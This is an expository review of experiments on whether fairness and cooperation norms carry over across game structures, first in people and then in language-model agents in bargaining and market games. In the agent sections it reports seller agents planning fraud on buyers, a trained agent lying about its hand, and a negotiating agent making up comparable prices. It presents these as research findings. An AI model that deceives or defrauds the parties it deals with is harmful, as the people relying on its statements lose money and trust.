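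Comparing societies can't establish whether norms carry over from one structure to another, because people weren't randomly assigned the partners they grew up with. Experimenters can approximate that assignment on a small scale by giving people a short history of interaction under one set of rules and then changing the rules.

### Long games, short games and what came after

David Rand and colleagues have proposed the *social heuristics hypothesis*, which predicts that norms carry over. It holds that people adopt as a rule of thumb whatever behaviour usually benefits them in daily life, and apply it without much thought. In an unusual situation, such as an anonymous game played only once, they have to stop and think to notice that the rule will cost them money. Because thinking takes time and effort, the rule may still be worth having even if it is occasionally wrong.

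In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether norms carry over in an experiment with 96 people at Harvard. Each person first played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round, the pair either continued or split up and found new partners. Chance determined whether a session had long or short games.

| | Long games | Short games |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation probability | 7/8 | 1/8 |
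| Expected rounds with each partner | 8 | 1.14 |
| Both cooperate | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one defects | Defector 5, cooperator 0 | Defector 6, cooperator 0 |
| Number of games | 10 | 45 |
| Choices to cooperate | 71% | 15% |

In the long games, cooperating earns more than defecting if enough partners cooperate in return. Suppose half of the possible partners always defect and half play tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation. Over eight expected rounds, a tit-for-tat player earns 4 per round with another tit-for-tat player, for a total of 32. With a defector, it earns nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the other seven, for a total of 7. Its average is 19.5. A player who always defects earns 12 with a tit-for-tat player (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other seven) and 8 with another defector, for an average of 10.

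In the short games, defecting against a cooperator earns 6 instead of 4, an immediate gain of 2. The worst the partner can do in response is defect for the rest of the game, which lowers the defector's payoff by 3 per round. But on average only one-seventh of a further round follows, so the expected loss is 3/7, or about 0.43. This is less than the gain, so no threat between the two partners can make cooperation worthwhile. (A footnote in the paper gives the loss as about 0.33, which does not affect the conclusion.)

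The treatments therefore differ in payoffs as well as length. The difference in length alone would have reversed the incentives. With the long games' payoffs, defecting in a short game would still gain 1 and lose 0.43, and with the short games' payoffs, defecting in a long game would gain 2 and could lose 21. But the higher temptation may have made the short games feel harsher, and people in them also met far more partners, so the experiment can't show how much of any later difference comes from length.

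Everyone then played several games once each, with new anonymous partners and no feedback between games. In the table, the *trustor* is the player who could hand over money in the trust game, and the *trustee* is the one who could return some of it.

| Decision | After short games | After long games |
|---|---|---|
| Share given as dictator | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Share contributed to the public good | 26.2% | 39.5% |
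| Share returned as trustee | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Trustors who handed over the money | 46% | 55% (difference not significant) |
| Share offered in the ultimatum game | 35.0% | 38.3% |
| Minimum acceptable offer | 25.6% | 21.5% (difference not significant) |

Gifts in the dictator game were more than twice as large after long games as after short ones, while ultimatum offers were only about three points higher. This makes sense if the habit mainly affects generosity, because even a selfish proposer has to offer something when the other player can refuse. After short games, people offered 25.5 points more as proposers than they gave as dictators, compared with 15.6 points more after long games. People who had learned to defect still made reasonable offers when the other player could refuse them.

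The responders' results give less support to the idea that long relationships produce a full fairness norm. Responders who had played long games did not insist on more. The minimum they would accept was slightly lower on average, although that difference may well be due to chance.

Peysakhovich and Rand assigned treatments to whole sessions, with only three sessions per treatment, which is a weakness. People in a session learn from one another, so the sample is closer to six independent groups than to 96 independent people. Peysakhovich and Rand adjusted their statistics for this, but such adjustments are unreliable with so few groups.

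### Fines, and people who stop to think

In a second experiment, 122 new people in ten sessions played long or short games, then a third-party punishment game in which the observer could spend up to 20 units, each taking 5 from the dictator. Observers who had played long games spent about a quarter more on punishing a dictator who gave nothing. They also targeted ungenerous dictators more precisely, since their spending fell more steeply as the gift rose. Punishment results were similar in a version where observers watched a prisoner's dilemma and could reward as well as punish.

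Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that people had come to regard cooperation as a norm to enforce. Some of their other results fit this less well. Observers' ratings of how inappropriate each choice was moved in the same direction as the fines, but not significantly. When people could punish members of their own group in a public goods game, they punished those who contributed less than themselves about as much after long games as after short ones.

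To test whether the habit works through quick, unreflective choices, the researchers gave everyone three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One was how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if ten printers print ten pages in ten seconds. The answer is ten seconds, but many people say 50. Among the 65 people in the first experiment who got at least one puzzle wrong, long games raised generosity by an average of 16 percentage points across the five decisions that involved giving or offering money. Among the 31 who got everything right, generosity was about three points lower after long games, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

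The gap between these groups is statistically significant for generosity, though 31 people split between two treatments provide only weak support for a theory of how the mind works. The evidence is even weaker for punishment. Long games made the intuitive group's fines significantly more selective and had no significant effect on those of the 28 reflective people, but the paper does not report a direct test of the difference between the two groups.

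An additional online experiment makes it less likely that people simply expected their new partners to be as nice or as nasty as the old ones. In it, 237 Americans played repeated games and then divided 80 cents with a stranger who had not taken part in those games. They gave the stranger 27.4 percent of the money after playing with cooperative partners and 16.5 percent after playing with defectors.

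In this online version, everyone had the same continuation probability, 0.8, and played games of the same length. The researchers varied only the partners' strategies, matching some people with four tit-for-tat players and others with four players who always defected. Giving still differed between the two groups. Across the whole set of results, then, a long relationship may produce generosity only because it usually leads partners to cooperate, and a long relationship with a defector may reduce generosity.

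People also don't seem to merely pass on kindness they have received. In *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?*, Capraro and Marcelletti (2014) compared people who received their starting money from the experimenters with people who received it through someone else's good deed. Across four comparisons and 572 people, the good deed never significantly increased giving or cooperation. But a single gift is a much weaker experience than fifty rounds of cooperation, so this is evidence against only the simplest version of the idea.

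### Enforcement from above

Repeated play can make it in people's interest to cooperate, and so can courts and inspectors. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms*, asked whether habits formed under an inspector also carry over. They had 516 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. In some groups, nobody checked contributions. In the others, each person faced a 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent chance of inspection every round, and anyone caught holding back points lost 1.5 points for each one. Afterwards, everyone played a dictator game and a third-party punishment game with new partners.

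Inspection raised contributions from 46 to 83 percent, and a 5 percent chance of inspection worked about as well as a 20 percent chance. In the later dictator game, giving was 32.4 percent among people from the inspected groups and 25.3 percent among people from the other groups. The difference arose because more people gave something, not because givers were more generous. People from the inspected groups spent 28.4 percent of the available money on punishment, compared with 25.6 percent for the others, but this difference was not significant.

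The order of the games may explain why this result differs from the one in *Habits of Virtue*. Inspection raised people's later spending on punishment, from about 20 to 32 percent, only when they acted as dictators before they punished. In the earlier experiment, everyone acted as a dictator immediately before acting as an observer. Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that people who have just kept everything avoid fining others for the same thing because it would be hypocritical. If so, past cooperation would affect punishment only indirectly, through people's own giving.

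They argue that the lack of a direct effect on punishment supports the social heuristics hypothesis, because the inspector rewarded contributing and never rewarded punishing. Yet Peysakhovich and Rand treated an increase in punishment as evidence that people absorb norms through the same process. If the hypothesis is consistent with both results, punishment is not yet a good test of it.

At the highest inspection rate, a player who held back one point lost 0.3 points in expected fines, while a player who contributed it lost at least 0.5, even after getting back a share of the pot. A selfish player should therefore have contributed nothing in any single round. People contributed anyway, and then gave more to strangers. So the habit they carried over was one that most of their group followed even though inspections had not made it profitable.

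Outside the laboratory, the same researchers found only a very weak form of the effect. Among 707 Americans, each additional step on a four-point scale of confidence in the police and courts was associated with giving 0.9 cents more out of 30. The link appeared again in a second sample of 1,705, but confidence explained less than 1 percent of the variation in giving in both samples. Confidence was not significantly related to punishment, which was measured only in the first sample.

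Other experiments broadly support the idea that enforced cooperation can spread. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two identical public goods games with enforcement in only one. Cooperation generally rose in the other game too. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they put this spillover at up to 30 to 40 percent of the direct effect and reported more generous preferences "even toward strangers".

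The effects of enforcement after it ends may depend on its form. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found that contributions stayed above their baseline after either rewards or sanctions stopped, and that the effect of rewards lasted longer. By contrast, an online experiment in Georgia found no carry-over from a strong punishment institution to later contributions. Incentives can even make behaviour worse. Stagnaro and colleagues cite an Israeli daycare centre where parents collected their children later after it introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they saw the fine as payment for the extra time.

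### People who played both kinds of game

If recent experience forms habits, the order of experiences should matter. At the Kellogg School of Management in the United States, 168 people played 25 rounds of long games and 25 rounds of short ones. Half started with the long games and half with the short ones. The continuation probabilities were again 7/8 and 1/8, but the payoffs were the same in both, so only the length of the game changed the incentives. Everyone also played a dictator game at the start and at the end.

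People adjusted quickly when they moved from short games to long ones, with cooperation jumping from 18 to 55 percent between one round and the next. When they moved the other way, cooperation fell only from 48 to 40 percent at first and then declined over the following games. This slow decline need not be carry-over from the long games, because cooperation started at a similar level and declined in a similar way when people played short games first. People may have brought a habit of cooperating from outside the laboratory, or they may simply need a few rounds to learn that cooperation does not benefit them in short games.

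The most recent structure had no apparent effect on giving in the dictator games. People who finished with long games gave 19.0 percent at the end, and people who finished with short games gave 19.6 percent. Both groups had given about 25 percent at the start. This does not contradict the result in *Habits of Virtue*, where people played only one kind of game, because everyone here played equal amounts of both. But it suggests that any habit from the long games is easy to offset. Cooperation in the long games was also lower than in the earlier study, so there may have been less of a habit to carry over.

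Peysakhovich and Rand cite mixed evidence on how long such effects last. In two experiments, cooperation stopped being worthwhile partway through. Cooperation started the second phase above its eventual level, then fell quickly. In a third experiment, people who had played trust games with a lasting partner later played a single game no differently from people who had met only strangers. Peysakhovich and Rand respond that daily life keeps reinforcing habits, because incentives outside the laboratory usually persist for years. They add that where several outcomes are stable, a brief effect can have lasting results by determining which one a group reaches first.

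### What people learn to accept from market prices

The experiments so far are mainly about whether people give. People in a market also learn what price to expect. In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky ran three experiments with 444 people in Zurich to examine how these expectations affect which offers people later refuse.

The main experiment had two phases of 15 periods each. In the first phase, people traded in a market where either two proposers competed to make a deal with one responder or two responders competed for one proposer's offer. Each deal divided 100 chips. A chip was worth three times as much money to a proposer as to a responder, so splitting the money equally required an offer of 75 chips. Offers averaged 78 chips when proposers competed and 31 when responders did.

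In the second phase, everyone played an ultimatum game without competition, so all responders faced the same rules. Both phases used random rematching. Responders who had come from the market with competing proposers at first demanded at least 49 chips on average, while those from the other market demanded at least 36. In money, these minimums were about 24 percent and 16 percent of the total.

The difference averaged about 10 chips over the whole second phase and had shrunk by roughly half by the end. This effect persisted more than most of those above, and it concerns the behaviour that long prisoner's dilemmas failed to change. The carryover seems fairly specific. Practice in cooperating makes people give more, and practice in receiving good offers makes them refuse bad ones.

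Herz and Taubinsky describe the change with a variant of the inequality model from the section on competition. A responder who feels entitled to a share r of the total money, and who dislikes falling short of it with strength β, has a minimum acceptable offer, in chips, of:

300βr / (2βr + β + 1)

There are two ways to reproduce the results. If β is 0.67 for everyone, the share people feel entitled to must be about 0.4 after competition among responders and 0.6 after competition among proposers. If everyone instead feels entitled to half, β must rise from 0.46 to 0.94. We can't tell from the minimums alone whether people learned a different idea of what is fair or kept the same idea and came to care about it more or less.

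Two further experiments separated the effect of the prices people saw from the effect of what they earned. In one, proposers and responders exchanged roles after the first phase, so people who had seen high offers but earned little as competing proposers now decided which offers to accept. In the other, everybody kept their role but learned the average offers in both markets, so people differed mainly in their own earnings. Herz and Taubinsky attribute 50 to 75 percent of the effect to the prices people had observed and 25 to 50 percent to what they had been paid. When the average share that a person had seen proposers offer rose by ten percentage points, their first minimum rose by 2.6 chips. A ten-point rise in their own share of the earnings raised it by 1.3 chips.

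Simple reinforcement learning does not explain this pattern, because a learner that responds only to its own rewards would learn nothing from other traders' prices. Responders' available actions also changed, from accepting or rejecting an offer in the first phase to naming a minimum in the second. A basic Q-table has no entry for an action the agent has never had, so a Q-learner would carry nothing over unless its designer specified which old situations and actions resembled the new ones.

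Proposers soon adjusted to the responders they faced. Over the 15 periods, their offers rose almost one for one with the minimums those responders would accept. This makes habit and present incentives harder to separate, because the proposers were responding to present incentives that came from what responders had become used to in another market. Similarly, a purchasing agent that seeks only profit could end up making fair offers because its partners had learned elsewhere to refuse unfair ones.

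### Why societies with lasting ties may offer strangers less

The laboratory results seem to conflict with the cross-cultural ones. In the laboratory, people who have had longer relationships give more to strangers. Yet people in small societies, who deal with the same few neighbours all their lives, often make lower offers to strangers than people in societies that depend on markets.

Part of the conflict may come from crediting long games with making people more generous, when short games may have made them less so. *Habits of Virtue* has no group that played neither kind of game, so it can't show which happened, but the second seems more likely. Dictators gave 22.7 percent after long games, while people in general give about 28 percent. At the Kellogg School, giving fell after people had played both kinds of game, although some decline might have occurred in any second dictator game. Peysakhovich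 and Rand predict that Americans with no training would behave much like those who had played long games, because they already live where cooperation is rewarded. If so, the experiment shows that people from a market society become less generous among defectors, but not that a lasting partner would make a villager who rarely meets strangers more generous.

The partners also differ. People in the long games met about ten anonymous strangers and found it beneficial to cooperate with most of them. This resembles regular trade with a shopkeeper more than life among relatives. People whose lasting partners are all relatives and neighbours may form an equally strong habit of cooperating, but apply it only to people they know. The field studies in Sierra Leone and Greenland fit this account, since both found villagers who favoured people they knew over others. Neither study tests this explanation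 directly. A direct test would need to train some people with partners they can recognise and others with anonymous ones, then compare how the two groups treat strangers.

What people learn from a lasting relationship matters too. Repetition can sustain almost any division, so people in long relationships need not learn to divide things equally. This would explain why the Machiguenga make low offers and Lamalera's whalers make high ones, since their everyday habits of sharing are very different. The online experiment supports this explanation because partners' behaviour affected later giving even though the games were equally long. So do the Zurich markets, where people carried over the level of offers they were used to. Of the possible reconciliations, this one has the most direct experimental support, and it also accounts for societies that share generously without much trade.

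Peysakhovich and Rand prefer an explanation based on institutions. They used repetition to represent anything that makes cooperation advantageous, and are "not claiming that repetition itself varies across cultures". A society with courts, contracts and traders' reputations may reward cooperation with strangers more than a village does, even if its people change partners more often. The inspection experiment shows that enforcement can have this effect, and the survey results are consistent with this, though the link is tiny. But the cross-cultural studies measured how much food people bought, not how well bargains were enforced.

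The two kinds of evidence may also reflect different processes. The laboratory games lasted less than 20 minutes, and their effects were largest among people who answered without much reflection. In daily life, people keep learning fairness norms into their mid-twenties. Long games raised ultimatum offers by about three percentage points, whereas average offers in the fifteen small-scale societies ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. Years of practice might produce a difference that large, but no experiment has yet tested this by varying the length of exposure.

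## Whether structure overrides what language-model agents inherit

A language model has done most of its learning before a hospital starts using it to place orders, so the market's rules normally affect it only through its prompt. If a developer keeps training the model by rewarding it for how its deals turn out, the training games can also change the model itself. Researchers have tried both prompting and further training, but most measured cooperation or profit rather than fair division.

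### The same models under different rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared structures directly by giving six models the same four games under several sets of rules. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was prompted to earn as many points as it could. In every game, each player is tempted to play selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate.

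- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players decides whether to give up 1 point, which returns half a point to everyone, including the giver.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player with the lower one gets that price plus $2, and the other gets it minus $2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other by a dollar.
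- **Trust game.** The first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the proceeds. An investment produces 20 points, which the second player either splits evenly or keeps. Without an investment, the two have only 8 points between them.

The models played single rounds, then played again with extra rules. Under repetition, a pair stayed together, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, players got a new partner every round and saw what that partner had done in its last three rounds. A fuller version of the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a program choose their moves based on who else had let it choose. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's move. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

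In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

| Rules | Average payoff | Lowest and highest model | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with one partner | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.99 |
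| New partners, short record | 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.40 | – |
| New partners, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.32 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 to 1.14 | 1.00 |

In single rounds, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. Its cooperation may not have been generosity, because it sometimes worked out which choice was better but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

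This is very different from the even splits that several models gave as dictators in Li and Shirado's experiments. The games and most of the models differ, but the instruction to maximise points is another likely reason. It gives the model a stake that Anagnou and Salge would call prompt-loaded, and that stake may outweigh whatever the model had learned about sharing.

Repetition made the same models far more cooperative. In their written reasoning, they mostly justified their choices by their own earnings and by strategy, and almost never mentioned a dislike of inequality or a wish to follow a social norm. But their training text probably included a great deal about repeated games, and a model trained on text that never mentioned tit-for-tat might not have responded to repetition in the same way. These models may therefore have inherited knowledge of when cooperation raises earnings, more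 than a preference for cooperation, from human text.

It is hard to tell how closely the models followed the incentives. In this prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation earns 2 a round, while a defector earns 3 once and then 1 a round if its partner never cooperates again. Cooperation is the better choice when the continuation probability is at least 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues also tried 0.7 and 0.9, and cooperation under repetition hardly changed. But a careful player should cooperate at all three values, so the result does not show whether the models would stop cooperating if defection earned more. A test at 0.3, where defection does earn more, would be more informative.

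Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, even though players could see each other's records. Under these rules, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. They punished defectors by defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time, but did not reward cooperators. Cooperation was slightly lower when players saw the fuller record, which should help them tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, and when further rounds were more likely, which should make a good reputation more valuable. In a market of purchasing agents, publishing everyone's record may therefore do little unless the agents can also use it well.

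Contracts and mediators worked best, and a simple contract shows why. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that a lone defector must give its partner 2 points. The defector's payoff falls from 3 points to 1, and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. Each player now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other or expect to meet it again.

Contracts produced the largest total gain but also the widest gap between models. The non-reasoning version of Gemini averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45 and Claude 0.56. Claude's figure varied a lot between games, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Under repetition, the gap between the highest and lowest earners was only 0.15.

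All four games measure cooperation. The trust game comes closest to testing how agents divide a payoff, since the second player chooses between splitting it evenly and keeping everything. But the second player has no options in between, and nobody can refuse a poor offer after seeing it.

### Ten rounds of the ultimatum game

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) tests division more directly. Language-model agents played the ultimatum game with profiles based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and backgrounds. In a single round, proposers offered an average of 41.0 out of 100, and responders were much more likely to refuse low offers. Both results resemble those from people.

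In a second version, 300 pairs of proposers and responders played for ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. The refusal rate rose through the middle rounds to a peak of 19.0 percent in the seventh, then dropped to about 2 percent by the end.

This fits poorly with the view that a lasting partner makes fairness profitable. The first offer in the longer game was no higher than the offer in a single round, so the prospect of further rounds did not make proposers more generous at the start. Offers then fell. Responders resisted for a while, but by the last round they almost always accepted about a quarter of the sum.

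The pattern resembles the model of Mandal and colleagues, in which a proposer gains from a long relationship if the responder eventually gives in. Self-interest might also explain when the responders stopped refusing, if they knew how many rounds remained. Suppose a responder offered 30 hopes that one refusal will raise every later offer to 40. Refusing forfeits 30 and gains 10 in each remaining round, so the responder breaks even if three rounds remain and loses if fewer do. Refusals peaked in the seventh round, after which three remained. The match may be a coincidence, since the figures of 30 and 40 are only illustrative.

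Guan and colleagues take the decline as a sign of human-like behaviour, because experiments with people who play repeatedly show similar patterns. The models could have learned those patterns from published results. Even so, the opening offers were fair and those in the tenth round were not. A hospital that tested its purchasing agent on a single order would overestimate how fairly the agent's partners would treat it by the tenth.

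### Sellers who know more than buyers

In many markets, only one side knows what a fair deal would be. A garage can replace a part that needed only cleaning, and the driver may never find out. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using GPT-5.1 agents as four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or large. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while a thorough one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

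Sellers set two prices and then diagnosed the problem. With no further rules, they could cheat by giving a cheap treatment for a large problem, giving a thorough one for a small problem, or charging for a thorough treatment they had not provided. Some sellers received no objective, while others were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the joint payoff.

When the market met only once, sellers with no objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, just like sellers told to maximise their own payoff. This makes it less likely that models act selfishly in single rounds only because they are told to maximise. The sellers with no objective charged an average of 8 for the thorough treatment. A buyer who paid that but received the cheap treatment, which works only half the time, would lose 3 on average, so buyers stayed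 away and the market collapsed.

An instruction to care about fairness removed most of the cheating but did not bring buyers back. The clearest case comes from a version in which buyers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers could not overcharge. Fairness-minded sellers set prices of 6 and 8, which would have split the gain from every treatment in half if they treated honestly, but no buyer came. Sellers with no objective set prices of 4 and 7, planned to cheat, and attracted every buyer. Buyers could not see the sellers' instructions, so they chose by price.

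Erlei and Meub then let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds. Prices fell quickly, and by the fourth round almost every buyer was buying from the self-interested sellers. The market recovered with repetition, but the fraud continued. Self-interested sellers planned to give the cheap treatment to nearly everyone with a large problem, and sellers with no objective were not much better. Buyers did little to discourage them, since once prices were low enough, buyers went back even when they were losing money.

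Letting buyers identify individual sellers had no consistent effect. With self-interested sellers, buyers in a market earned $55 in total when they could identify sellers and $160 when they could not. They would have earned $102 by staying out. With sellers who had no objective, buyers earned more when they could identify sellers, $184 compared with $103. These sellers also cheated slightly less when buyers could identify them.

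The income figures should be read with caution because three of the four reported totals exceed about $192, the most a market could have produced over 16 rounds if sellers had always given the cheap treatment. The sellers who attracted most of the buyers may have been more honest than the average seller.

All the agents also knew that the game would end after 16 rounds. A self-interested seller has no reason to be honest in the last round, so buyers should expect fraud then, however the seller behaved in round 15. That removes the seller's incentive to be honest in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the agents would behave in an open-ended relationship, but in this game one sentence about fairness in the seller's prompt reduced fraud far more than 15 extra rounds did. It may be hard to get companies to include such a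 sentence, because the sellers who cared only about joint gains lost money, and a company would soon stop using an agent like that.

Hidden information also affects how models divide the gain from an ordinary sale. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five of 2025's leading models. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, so neither knew how large the gain was. Sellers, who set the asking price, captured most of the gain in nearly every pairing. The seller took 68 percent when OpenAI's o3 played against itself, but only 52 percent when DeepSeek-V3 did.

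The o3 result shows that giving both sides the same model does not guarantee an even split. A model that offers half of a known sum may be unable to work out half of an unknown one. o3 also did not seem to aim for an even split, since as a seller it opened at three times its cost on average. Two hospitals dividing a $100 discount have an easier task because both know the amount.

### Reward training with a lasting partner

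All the models discussed so far kept the same parameters throughout their games. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) let two copies of a model keep learning as they played, each from its own reward only. They trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games, each lasting ten rounds with the same partner.

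One game was a prisoner's dilemma with the choices renamed A and B to make the game harder to recognise. Another involved dividing hats, books and balls that the two agents valued differently. The researchers designed the third, Trust-and-Split, to require communication. A round has four steps:

1. Each agent receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1.
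2. Each agent sends the other one message. It may tell the truth about its hand, lie or say something else.
3. Both agents state at the same time how many coins they want to keep. If their claims add up to ten or less, each gets what it claimed. Otherwise, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.
4. The game reveals both hands and both claims before the next round.

If the agents are honest and let the one with the winning hand take all ten coins, that agent earns 100 points and the other earns nothing. Each agent has the winning hand half the time on average, so both can expect 50 points a round. If both claim all the coins, each gets five, and the payoffs are 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5. So in this game, the agents split the coins evenly when both are greedy. When they cooperate, one agent takes everything each round, and their earnings even out only over time.

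Ordinary reward training led to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than the greedy payoff, then drifted towards defection. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, agents told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

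These agents had a lasting partner, a memory of earlier rounds and a discount factor of at least 0.9, the same conditions that led to even splits in the simulations of Zheng and colleagues. The known last round probably doesn't explain the difference, because Piche and colleagues saw no change when they trained on games of random length. A more likely explanation is that the games punish greed at different times. In the ultimatum game, a responder who insists on half can leave a greedy proposer with nothing in the same round. In Trust-and-Split, claiming more coins never lowers an agent's payoff in the current round, so any punishment has to come later. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma also never lowers the current round's payoff, and Anastassacos and colleagues found that two learners who met only each other learned to defect there too.

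### How Advantage Alignment changes the result

Ordinary reward training treats the partner as part of the environment and ignores how the agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. *Advantage Alignment*, a method first developed for small neural networks, changes the credit an agent receives for each choice. Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models.

1. Two agents play many ten-round games. Several games share the same random draws, so luck with the hands does not distort comparisons between them.
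2. For each agent and each round, the program adds up the rewards from that round onwards, with less weight on later ones. It then subtracts the average from the other games with the same draws. The result is the agent's *advantage*, which is positive if things went better than usual from that point.
3. Ordinary training would use this number alone, making choices with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.
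4. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, which multiplies the partner's advantage in the current round by a weighted sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds.

If A is the agent's own advantage and B is its partner's, the credit for a choice in round t is:

credit = Aₜ + βγ × Bₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent's advantage was 2 in the first round, which is discounted to 1.8 in the second. In the second round the agent gives up some coins, for an advantage of −1 for itself and 3 for its partner. Ordinary training would discourage that choice. Advantage Alignment adds 0.9 × 3 × 1.8, or 4.86, which brings the total credit to 3.86 and makes the agent more likely to be generous again. If its first-round advantage had been −2, the added term would be −4.86 and the total −5.86, which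 would discourage generosity much more strongly than ordinary training does.

The agent learns to help a partner when things have been going well and to hold back when they have been going badly. It needs its partner's rewards for this calculation only during training. In about half of the training games, the agent faces an earlier version of itself, which keeps it from adapting only to its latest partner.

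With Qwen 2.5 7B, the method produced agents that mostly cooperated with each other and retaliated against greedy ones. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 points a round with each other, compared with 27.5 for greedy pairs. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 while their opponents earned 30.0. Agents trained to maximise the sum of both rewards earned nearly 50 points with each other, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, who earned 50.6.

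In a further test, a new agent learned by ordinary reward training against a fixed opponent. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, it learned to take most of the gain, sometimes by lying about which hand beats which. It learned to cooperate when the opponent was an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, because greed no longer earned it more reward. This is good evidence that a lasting partner can make a selfish learner cooperate, provided that the partner retaliates and the learner has time to learn this.

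The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, ended in malformed output. The successful agents also took some advantage of partners that never retaliated, earning 44.9 points to the partners' 37.1. They had learned to reciprocate but not to treat every partner equally.

### Training for a better bargain

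Developers who sell negotiating agents are more likely to reward them for getting a good deal. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model (4 billion parameters) by rewarding it for how well it did for the person it represented. The six tasks included dividing items, agreeing on a salary package and haggling over second-hand goods.

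Training made the agent concede less and refuse more. Before training, rejections made up no more than 3 percent of its actions in the tasks where the researchers counted them. They rose to about 14 percent in one item-division task and 20 percent in the salary task. In one sale, with a listing price of $275 and a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer opened at $150, refused $250 and paid $190. It also learned to cite prices of comparable goods, although it had no information about any and made some of them up.

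Training changed the division of gains most in a marketplace task, where the agent represented a buyer. The untrained agent captured 17 percent of the available gain, while the trained agent captured 84 percent, leaving the seller with at most 16 percent. Training therefore moved the division well past an even split in the buyer's favor, rather than only correcting the agent's tendency to give too much away.

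The reward did include an idea of fairness in the two item-division tasks. Hua and colleagues calculated the best result an agent could get from an efficient division in which neither side would prefer the other's share. The reward rose most steeply around that point but kept rising beyond it. If the fair benchmark is 60 percent of the maximum score, their formula gives a reward of 0.27 for reaching 40 percent, 0.54 for 60 and 0.82 for 80. An agent therefore gained about as much reward by going from the fair result to 80 percent as by going from 40 percent to the fair result.

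Reward training does not always produce tougher bargainers. Bergemann and colleagues also trained Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first to imitate successful negotiations by a stronger model, and then with rewards while bargaining against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled their share of the gain. For the smaller model as a buyer, the share rose from 22 to 41 percent, then fell to 20 after the reward stage. Imitation also reduced the number of deals, and the reward stage raised it again. The larger model as a seller closed 97 percent of possible deals before training, 49 percent after imitation and 99 percent after the reward stage.

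Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which was zero both for walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss. Closing a deal could never lower the reward, so the models learned to close deals. This can't be the whole explanation, because a buyer in the marketplace task of Hua and colleagues also got nothing for walking away and became much tougher. The two projects used different opponents and training methods, and in the first, the bargaining reward competed with rewards for correctly formatted messages and consistent offers. Whatever the cause, a hospital that knows a developer trained an agent on bargaining still can't tell whether the agent will be greedy or give in too easily.

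None of the three training projects measured a fairness norm. Piche and colleagues came closest, since their agents reacted to greedy partners in a way that helped sustain cooperation, but they measured only total reward. The other two measured the trained side's gain, how often it reached a deal and how it bargained. Nobody checked whether the trained agents would fine someone for treating a third party badly, or whether a group of them would settle on an even split and enforce it.

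### From training games to other games

People who had played long games gave more to strangers afterwards. The corresponding test for a language model would be to train it with a lasting partner and then give it a single deal with a stranger, or the other way round. These three projects tested their agents with new opponents or new types of game, but did not change whether partners would meet again.

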